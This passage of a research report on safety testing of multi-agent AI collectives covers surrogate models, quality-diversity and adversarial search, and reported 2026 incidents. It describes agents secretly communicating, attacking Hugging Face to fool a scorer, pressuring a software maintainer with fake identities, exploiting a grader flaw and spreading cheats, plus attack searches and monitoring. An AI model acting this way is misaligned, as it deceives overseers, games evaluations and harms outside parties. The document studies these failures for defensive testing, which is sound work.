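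In simulated financial trading, the surrogate did not produce the occasional extreme price movements reported in the original. These movements appeared when Itkin increased the effect of each trade on the price, but that setting can't be learned by asking agents what they would do. This seriously limits safety testing, since rare extremes are often what the tester wants to predict.

### Measuring agents in the right context

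*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) provides the best test of surrogates on networks. It simulated 1,000 agents on a social network, using a small open model, mistral:7b. A few agents began by sharing a post. Each of the others learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and decided whether to share it too. The simulations used four political posts and three kinds of network: one with an average of two contacts per agent, one with an average of five, and one with a few highly connected agents.

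The surrogate was built by asking single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers. The answers depended on the number of contacts as well as the proportion who had shared the post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

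An agent decides again each time another contact shares the post. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing when m of k contacts have done so, the probability that the agent has shared by that point is:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent shares a post with probability 10% after one contact shares it, 20% after a second and 30% after a third, the chance that it has shared the post after all three is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Baumann and Starnini put probabilities of this kind into a mean-field model that also included how contacts were distributed across the network. With a few small deviations, the model predicted how far posts spread among the 1,000 full agents and how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

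The predictions failed when the researchers averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. On the network with highly connected agents, this averaged surrogate predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers could spread any of the posts to most of the population. With the full agents, between 5.6% and 14.7% had to start sharing, depending on the post. On the sparsest network, the surrogate predicted that a post about gun rights would not take off, but it could actually spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%. The predictions also failed when the researchers used the responses of an agent with 155 contacts for everyone.

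The error disappeared on a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, and it grew as the numbers of contacts became more unequal. Baumann and Starnini show that no correction based only on the network's statistics can remove the error, because it also depends on the post. A tester who wants to make predictions for a new network therefore needs to measure agents with the numbers of contacts that occur in that network.

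These measurements took about two million queries per post to cover up to 155 contacts. A full simulation on the most unequal network needs at most about 6,000, since agents have about six contacts on average and decide once for each contact that shares. Two million queries would therefore be enough for more than 300 full simulations. The surrogate saves queries only if the tester uses it for many networks, sizes or starting conditions.

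Baumann and Starnini expected the successful predictions, because their agents remember nothing and see only the two numbers that the researchers measured. Their main contribution is to show how badly predictions can fail when researchers measure only one of those numbers. Deployed agents react to much more, including who sent a message and what it said.

### Where the predictions have been checked

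A surrogate can also predict which kind of collective will do best at a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Google researchers tested 180 configurations and fitted a statistical model to the results. The model identified the best architecture, such as a team with a central coordinator, for 87% of unseen tasks. This could help a developer decide which designs to consider. But the model predicts only task performance, and the architecture that performs best could still be prone to collusion or other failures that the scores don't measure.

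The surrogates that predict how a population behaves have mostly been checked on simple choices.

| Surrogate | Agents' choice | Memory | What it was checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | One of two words | Last five encounters | Real agents, for three combinations of model and word pair |
| De Marzo and colleagues (2026) | One of two opinions | None | Groups of 50 on nine models |
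| Baumann and Starnini | Share a post or not | None | 1,000 agents on one model |
| Itkin | Varied, such as whether to work | Short in most cases | Published results, mostly using DeepSeek in place of the original model |

Itkin wrote down predictions before running several of the tests, which would normally make the results more convincing. But the predictions and results entered the project's public record together, so readers can't confirm from it which came first, as Itkin acknowledges.

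Memory is one of the main obstacles to using these methods for more realistic agents. With two possible words and five remembered encounters, Flint and colleagues needed 1,365 probabilities. Ten encounters would require 1.4 million, and twenty about 1.5 trillion. If agents can write anything, nobody can list all the possible memories.

Some memories may have too little effect to matter. When Itkin measured how past interactions changed DeepSeek's attitudes, the influence came mostly from the last few interactions, and older ones had none. A surrogate for those agents could safely ignore older interactions, but a surrogate for an agent like Kade in Emergence World, who retaliated only after a second fire, could do so only if the tester already knew that repeated attacks mattered.

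A tester can reduce the risk by using the surrogate to find the size at which behaviour should change, then running full agents in populations smaller and larger than that. This takes little compute for the Llama populations whose preference reverses at six agents, and Flint and colleagues found that full agents closely matched the surrogate for that pair of words. It is much harder for the Qwen populations that still vary at around 10,000 agents, because one round of 10,000 encounters would take 20,000 model calls and a run can last up to 1,000 rounds.

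## Can a directed search find failures that sampling misses?

Random sampling can miss a rare failure even after 30,000 runs, partly because it doesn't use earlier results to choose the next configuration. Even if one configuration comes close to failing, the next is no more likely to resemble it.

A directed search uses earlier results to decide what to run next. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as how far prices rose in a market. The search then tries configurations similar to those with the worst scores. This works only if configurations that nearly fail tend to resemble those that do fail. The all-Claude town in Emergence World had no crime, so scoring towns by crime would have given no sign there that arson could make a Claude agent retaliate.

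### Near-collisions in simulated airspace

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. Each aircraft has its own copy, and the copies exchange messages to avoid sending two aircraft the same way. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

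In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls the random events in a simulation, which here were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The algorithm's score has two parts:

- At every step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose, so unlikely events lower the score.
- At the end, it loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft, unless there was a near-collision.

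Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the failures it finds, the algorithm favors the most likely ones. This matters because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong. For example, a self-driving car can't avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

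Lee and colleagues started searches from 100 two-aircraft encounters, simulated each 2,000 times, and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

That comparison may overstate the search's advantage, because both methods had to use fixed starting positions. Lee and colleagues also quote a random test of almost six million encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters would include about 35 near-collisions. The two simulations differ, so this is only a rough check, but sampling might have done much better if the starting positions had varied.

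With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of them came from a coordination flaw that a test with two aircraft could not have revealed. Each pair of aircraft agrees which will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they fly around it. In the encounters where the flaw appeared, all three got conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation.

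The method can also compare two systems by searching for encounters where one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions for each type of encounter. Searches from 10 positions found an encounter where only ACAS X failed, and searches from 22 found one where only the older system failed. A developer could use the same approach to look for failures that appear only after a model upgrade.

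### Looking for many failures at once

A search for the single best score may keep finding the same weakness. Quality-diversity search instead looks for many different failures. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015.

As an example, suppose ten agents fish from a shared lake. Each agent runs on model A or model B, and any two agents may or may not be able to exchange messages. There are about 3.6 × 10^16 configurations. The tester wants to know which ones lead the agents to empty the lake, and proceeds as follows:

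1. Choose the axes. Here they are the number of agents on model A and the number of connections.
2. Divide each axis into bands, which gives a grid of cells.
3. Run a few random configurations, score each by the share of fish lost, and store them in their cells.
4. Pick a stored configuration and alter it slightly, for example by adding a connection.
5. Run the altered configuration and work out its score and cell.
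6. Store it if its cell is empty or if it lost more fish than the configuration already there. Otherwise discard it. Then return to step 4.

The stored configurations form the archive. With invented numbers, it might eventually look like this:

| Agents on model A | 0–15 connections | 16–30 connections | 31–45 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 10% lost | 15% lost | 20% lost |
| 4–6 | 20% lost | 30% lost | 45% lost |
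| 7–10 | 25% lost | 50% lost | 80% lost |

The search might reach the 80% case by starting from the configuration in the middle of the table, which has five agents on model A and 28 connections. It first adds four connections. The new configuration loses 45% of the fish, and the search puts it in an empty cell. The search then moves two agents from model B to model A, and the loss rises to 80%. A search that kept only the worst case so far might have discarded the middle configuration, because it was a mild failure, even though it was only two changes away from a serious one.

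Random sampling would rarely produce configurations in the corners of this table. If a coin toss decided each agent's model and each connection, 97% of the networks would have between 16 and 30 connections, and only about one configuration in 720 would fall in the bottom right cell. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) likewise notes that randomly placed objects in robot tests are almost never very close together or very far apart.

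An archive can also show where failures stop. In one of Nikolaidis's examples, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants. The search found no timeouts when the objects were far enough apart, no matter how erratic the steering was, but it found failures even with nearly perfect steering when the objects were closer together.

### A search for weaknesses in a football team

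Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used MAP-Elites in their tool, MADRID, to test TiZero, a team of AI players that had learned simulated football over 45 days of training. TiZero's ten outfield players act separately but share one neural network, so they are a homogeneous collective, though they are not language models.

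Each case was a starting position for the 20 outfield players and the ball. MADRID sorted the cases into 8,160 cells, one for each combination of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball could be and 51 reference teams. The reference teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots. To create a new case, the search moved the players and ball in a stored case by small random amounts. The simulator then played 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.

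The score was TiZero's regret:

regret = reference team's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself

Scoring a goal counts as 1, conceding one as −1 and no goal as 0. If a reference team does better than TiZero from the same position, the position was not hopeless. Because the same position can play out differently each time, MADRID averaged the scores from four repeats.

Average regret on random positions was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than all the reference teams. A search of 5,000 steps took about 8.5 days, and in about 90% of the cases it found, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero. The reference teams scored about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to offside players, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. In some cases, the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker without support.

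Samvelyan and colleagues also tried keeping the archive but drawing every new position from scratch. This did about as well at first and then fell behind, so altering stored cases helps beyond just sorting them into cells.

The search selected positions where TiZero did badly, so the 70% figure does not estimate how often TiZero concedes in ordinary play. Some of those positions may never arise in a match, because the search began with players placed at random. Lee and colleagues had the same doubt about one of their near-collisions, because it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

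### Searching both sides of a contest

MADRID's reference teams never changed, but a fraudster will change tactics when a bank's agent improves. Coevolutionary search deals with this by improving both sides in turn. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, GAME, in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*. GAME searches for varied strategies for one side against a fixed set of opponents, then uses a varied group of the best strategies as the fixed opponents for the other side's turn.

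Anne and colleagues used a card game to compare GAME with ordinary MAP-Elites, which built decks to beat a single fixed deck. GAME's decks were significantly stronger in 7 of 10 comparisons but filled only 27–38% of the cells, compared with 62–72% for MAP-Elites. With the same number of runs, a tester therefore gets either stronger attacks or a wider variety of them.

In a simulated battle, one of three GAME searches produced an arms race. The share of Red strategies that attacked the weakest archers rose from 0% to 40%, while the share of Blue strategies that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Strategies in the other two searches hardly used either tactic, so a tester who ran only one search could easily have missed the arms race.

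*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, a follow-up by Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), improves how GAME chooses opponents. The new method holds a tournament and treats two opponents as different if they produce different rankings of their rivals. This produced stronger and more varied strategies in Pong and two chasing games. GAME still handles only two sides, whereas a marketplace can have many.

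### Searches with language model agents

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) reports a two-sided search using language model agents. One agent holds private information and another tries to get it, and the search rewrites the attacker's and the defender's instructions in turn. The attacker began with direct requests, moved on to false claims of consent and urgency, and later sent fake consent messages written as if they came from the person whose data it wanted. This trick worked even though the messages came from the attacker's own email account, and it would not have fooled a person.

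That search changed the agents' instructions but not the make-up of the group. Few searches change the make-up, and most of those are designed to find better teams. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentBreeder, which uses quality-diversity search to design agent teams and scores them on both ability and safety. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports a search that could change the number of agents, their types and their connections. It scored each team as 1 ÷ (1 + number of failures), so rewarding low scores instead would make it search for failure-prone teams.

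FLARE, the tool from Hui and colleagues, comes closest to searching for failures across configurations. It repeatedly alters the agents' settings and the paths their work can take, then checks the logs for failures. But nobody seems to have published a quality-diversity search like the one in the lake example, which looks for the most harmful mixes of underlying models. The best-known safety use of MAP-Elites on language models is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which was inspired by MADRID and searched for prompts that make a single model misbehave.

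### Why agent mixes are hard to search

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. A search of 5,000 steps with four runs per step, as in MADRID, needs at least 20,000 runs, which would take more than a century of computing time in Keppo and colleagues' pricing market. Nikolaidis recommends searching with a surrogate model, running some of the results in the full simulator, and using those runs to improve the surrogate. The final archive contains only cases from the full simulator, so the surrogate can't add false failures to it, though it can still steer the search away from real ones.

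Noise can also mislead the search, because MAP-Elites keeps the worst result it has seen, even if that result was bad luck. If the search runs 2,000 configurations four times each, and each configuration fails 20% of the time, about three will fail all four runs by chance. Those three could displace a configuration that really fails 75% of the time. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that archive methods assume repeatable scores, while agents' results vary even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. A tester should therefore rerun the stored cases and report the failure rate from the new runs only.

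The number of things to vary also grows quickly with the number of agents. A starting position in MADRID is 42 numbers, two for each player and two for the ball. Ten agents have 45 possible connections between pairs, and 100 agents have 4,950. In the version of MAP-Elites that MADRID used, doubling the number of parameters roughly quadruples the search algorithm's computing time, not counting the simulations.

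The archive is diverse only along the axes its designer chose. In the lake example, the search could find one disastrous network with 32 connections and never report another that fails for a different reason, because both belong in the same cell. Adding axes helps, but the grid soon becomes too large to fill. With ten bands per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million.

GAME can avoid hand-picked axes by using an image model to compare videos of the simulations. In the battle game, this produced more varied results than two simpler descriptions of behaviour. But Anne and colleagues measured variety with the same image model, which favoured the image-model version. Videos would also reveal little about agents whose important behaviour is in their messages.

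Finally, a search can exploit faults in the simulator. In GAME's card game, a simple program that ignored card combinations played the decks. The evolved decks typically had 29 creatures among their 30 cards, although creatures make up only 65% of the available cards. The search found decks that suited the program, and a skilled player might prefer very different ones. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres, but their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would make pilots less likely to fly that way.

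### What it means when a search finds nothing

If a directed search finds a failure, that is strong evidence that the failure can happen, at least in the simulator, even though the search was designed to find failures. The tester can rerun the failed simulation, read the log and look for the cause.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found no near-collision, and they say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. The 3/n rule does not help, because it requires runs drawn in proportion to expected use, and a directed search is designed to draw them differently.

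The missing number is the search's power, meaning the probability that it would find a failure of a certain kind if one existed. Let q be the tester's estimate, before the search, of the probability that such a failure exists, and let s be the power. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

q(1 − s) ÷ [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

If q is 50% and the power is 90%, an empty search lowers the probability that a failure exists to 9%. If the power is only 20%, the probability is still 44%. A tester who doesn't know the power can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

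A tester can measure a search's power by planting failures and counting how many the search finds. In the lake example, the tester could instruct one agent to overfish and the others to copy any neighbour they have seen overfish twice. The failure would spread quickly in a well-connected group and slowly, or not at all, in a sparsely connected one. Requiring five or ten sightings instead of two would make the failure harder to find. If the search found 20 out of 20 such failures, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the search has at least 86% power against failures of that kind.

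No one seems to have published results from planting failures in collectives of language model agents. The nearest example is the coordination flaw that Lee and colleagues found in the three-aircraft encounters. They learned only afterwards that the developers already knew about it, so their search was a successful but unplanned blind test. But one success in one attempt is consistent with as low as a 5% chance of detecting a given flaw, and they do not report whether the developers knew of other flaws that the search missed.

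Planted failures may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if the person who plants them also chose the axes. A separate team could plant them without telling the searchers what to look for. The measured power would still apply only to similar failures. A tester who found all 20 cases of copied overfishing would still know little about whether the same search could detect agents that secretly divide the lake among themselves.

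## Which collective failures appeared where no test was looking?

A directed search can vary only the factors its designer thought to include. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind each found agents affecting one another in ways nobody had planned to test.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI agents can attack software. In each task, the agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents at once, intending each to work alone with no connections to the others.

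*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found they could leave one another messages through an internal service they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

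An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main message board with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They divided the work, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

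None of this improved the agents' scores. Most had already worked out the right flag by a shortcut. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check.

### Why the agents joined in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several causes. The best supported is that many tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

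Persistence also contributed. Agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the board. Some had budgets far larger than any OpenAI offers its customers.

Agents also took on goals from their peers. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack soon joined in.

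That figure probably overstates the group's influence. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several reasons). Most apparently had their own motive, although the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. To separate the group's influence from the agents' own motives, a tester could give agents the same impossible tasks with either an empty board or a busy one.

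The last cause is multi-agent training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, and the training process then rewarded them. OpenAI believes the habit spread from there. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during one training run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

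Some agents refused to take part, but a scan of the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

### Signs that staff saw but did not understand

Agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May, and OpenAI staff came across the activity several times before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
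| 27 June | An alert that led to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | An outage caused by heavy agent activity | Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the runs and linked them to the attack the next day |

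Staff treated the July outage as a security problem and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They then resumed testing, assuming the agents could not communicate, although a colleague had first seen them do so about six weeks earlier. The agents had a new message board within two days.

The attack required several conditions at once, and OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but unauthorised communication alone was less unusual. Outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (Clark, *Import AI 472*, 2026). The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they used the wiki for roughly two months (Fortune, 2026) to share answers to their task. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

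### How much the investigators could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had seven agreed questions to answer, which did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the model that powered about 95% of the agents involved.

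The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This was too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was an obvious small test.

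METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, which affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about the agents' motives. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but they had no comparable check on why the agents acted.

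### Offers of help between separate runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar on a smaller scale. In July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent used several made-up identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

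Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The actions were closely connected and some runs used what earlier ones had left, so this 21% should not be treated as a failure rate. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it was too slow to reconsider that judgement as models improved.

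### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind set out to study a collective, but it was not testing whether the agents would cheat. Its researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers told them not to cheat and that they would get no credit for cheating.

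*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), quoted by Clark, reports that the agents solved 37 problems properly in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a proof. The system added that agent's fake proofs to the library, where other agents studied and copied them. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

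The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

- Exploiters (9%) ignored the rule and used the flaw.
- Converts (5%) held back at first, then cheated when they saw others winning that way.
- Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat, and variously warned other agents, filed complaints or stopped work in protest.
- Unaware solvers (62%) never noticed the flaw before the problems ran out.

The overall cheating rate of 14% is a poor measure of how agents respond to a flaw they know about, because most of them never knew about this one. Of the 38 agents that did know, 14 (37%) cheated. A longer problem list would have given more of them the chance to cheat.

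The whistleblowers could not stop the cheating because they had no power to remove fake proofs and nobody was reading their complaints during the run. But 24 of DeepMind's agents objected, whereas none of OpenAI's agents alerted a human. This may be because DeepMind had given its agents a place to complain. The models and tasks also differed, and most of the agents on OpenAI's board had arrived there while looking for a way to cheat.

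The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. The DeepMind researchers argue that fixing the grader would not be enough, because agents would find the next flaw faster than people could repair it.

### Turning a surprise into a planned test

DeepMind's run could not show why the cheating spread, because an agent that opened the library learned all at once that a trick worked, that the grader accepted it and that its rivals were using it. Vaid separated these influences in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main measure and a predicted range for the result, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

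The cheating rate was 94% after an accepted cheat and 4% among agents that saw only honest work. Other experiments changed smaller details of what the agents saw.

| Comparison | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Cheat marked as accepted, or accepted and then reversed by an audit | 96% or 68% |
| Honest agent posts a warning when the cheat has no label, or after the system has accepted it | 20% or 82% |
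| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat or an empty record | 70% or 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes, after the same two starts | 39% or 32% |

The warning experiment suggests that DeepMind's whistleblowers failed partly because they spoke up after the grader had accepted the fake proofs. Rejecting the cheats wouldn't fully solve the problem, though. When Vaid had an AI reviewer check the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

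Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On one of two programming problems, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 submissions were honest, so a tester who had tried only that one would have concluded that cheating does not spread through networks.

Even these planned experiments revealed factors Vaid had not expected to matter. In an early experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to the sentence in their instructions about accepted code. Later, some agents in the networks cheated before any of their neighbours had. A follow-up found almost no cheating in teams of 7 or 256 with an empty record, so size did not explain the cheating. But seeing six honest teammates fail raised the rate to 14%.

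OpenAI has also built a test based on its incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. To test the influence of peers as well, OpenAI would need to add other agents to the environment and give the model a way to reach them.

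### Untested values and missing factors

Testers may know that a factor matters but not try the value that causes a failure, such as a sixth Llama agent in the naming game. They may also overlook a factor entirely, as with the service that ExploitGym agents used to leave messages.

A coverage figure can reveal only the first kind of gap. Suppose a tester lists two models, 898 tasks and three reasoning budgets, and runs all 5,388 combinations. Coverage is 100%. The tester then learns that it also matters whether agents can see traces of other runs. Adding this yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so the same tests now give 50% coverage. If ten such factors were missing, the true figure would be 0.1%.

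Running more tests doesn't help if they all leave out the same factor. A collective that always fails when its agents can communicate will pass any number of tests in which they can't.

A listed factor can also take a different value during a run from the one in the test plan. OpenAI's setting for communication between agents was off for these runs, but 1,200 agents communicated anyway and shared answers. A coverage report based on the settings would have counted them as tests of isolated agents. It would also have treated their results as independent, a condition of the 3/n rule. Testers should therefore calculate coverage from logs of what happened and not from the settings alone.

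To find a missing factor, someone usually has to notice behaviour that the test was not designed to measure. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate already knowing what to look for, but staff could have spotted the message board without hindsight because they had seen one in May. If they had added communication between runs to the list of factors at that point, OpenAI could have tried ExploitGym with a small group of agents and a closely watched message board before launching tens of thousands of agents.

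## Do simulated results predict deployed behaviour?

A tester could list every factor that matters in a testbed and still be wrong about deployed behaviour, because the testbed may differ from the real setting. External validity is the degree to which a result carries over from the testbed to the real setting. It depends on the answers to at least five questions, which the table applies to the five-seller pricing market.

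| Question | The pricing market |
|---|---|
| Are the agents the ones that will be deployed? | One DeepSeek model plays every seller, but real shops would choose their own models and write their own prompts |
| Are the environment and incentives realistic? | One fixed formula turns prices into sales |
| Are people and outside agents present? | No shopper complains and no manager steps in |
| Is the run long enough? | 1,000 rounds cover almost three years of daily price changes, but less than a day if sellers change prices every minute |
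| Do the agents treat it as real? | A model may recognise the set-up from published economics experiments |

### The deployed agents or a stand-in

Many simulations use language model agents to study people. The model plays a voter or a social media user, and the researchers have to show that it behaves like one. A company testing its own AI agents doesn't have this problem, because it can run the same model, instructions and tools in the testbed as in deployment. That removes the first gap, but the other four remain.

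To predict deployed behaviour, a simulation has to copy the deployed agents exactly. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and described the same profit-seeking player in several formats, such as a paragraph of prose or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's by only one point. A seller who knows which model a rival uses, and roughly what the rival's prompt says, could therefore still badly mispredict how the rival's agent will behave.

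The environment is harder to copy than the agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of competing agents often use markets with only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. Real marketplaces have many more participants, who can find new ways to deal with one another.

### Comparisons with real online platforms

Most attempts to check simulations against reality come from research that simulates people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such simulations. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Most of the 35 reported a single run.

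Comparisons with real data often measured the wrong thing. Researchers usually simulate social media to test a feature such as a ranking algorithm, but many checked whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the check has to fit the purpose, which here means checking when and how users react to one another. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly warns that people may use a simulator to guide policy when researchers have shown only that it produces plausible text.

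*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* makes a more careful comparison, between 30 simulated months of a technology forum and 30 real months on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The numbers of users and new posts matched well, but the researchers had set the simulation's growth and posting rates using other months of Voat data, so this match is weak evidence that the agents behave like people. The discussions were less realistic. Simulated threads were too long, and the same pairs of users met again too rarely, perhaps because the agents had no memory of their own. Opening posts were too toxic, and comments were not toxic enough.

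A harder test is to predict an event outside the data used to build the simulation. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) modelled 195 Telegram channels using posts from March to May 2025, then compared the simulation with real activity over the next three months, which included the June war between Iran and Israel. Simulated daily activity correlated with real activity at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for simpler statistical methods. The simulated channels reacted to the war without being instructed to, but their surge in messages was smaller than the real one. On the first day of the war, the real channels posted ten times as much about the conflict as on a typical day that summer.

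The simulation was much less useful for its main purpose, testing software that detects coordinated propaganda. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns written by a language model in both the real and the simulated messages. In the real messages, a detector that compares meanings could find loud campaigns even after rewording or translation. In the simulation, every detector failed because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the planted messages did not stand out. Someone who had only the simulation would have rejected a detector that partly works, so a high correlation for daily activity does not mean a testbed is good evidence for other claims.

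### What live populations of agents reveal

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and their owners write their instructions. The site has features most testbeds lack, including thousands of separate agent owners and months of activity.

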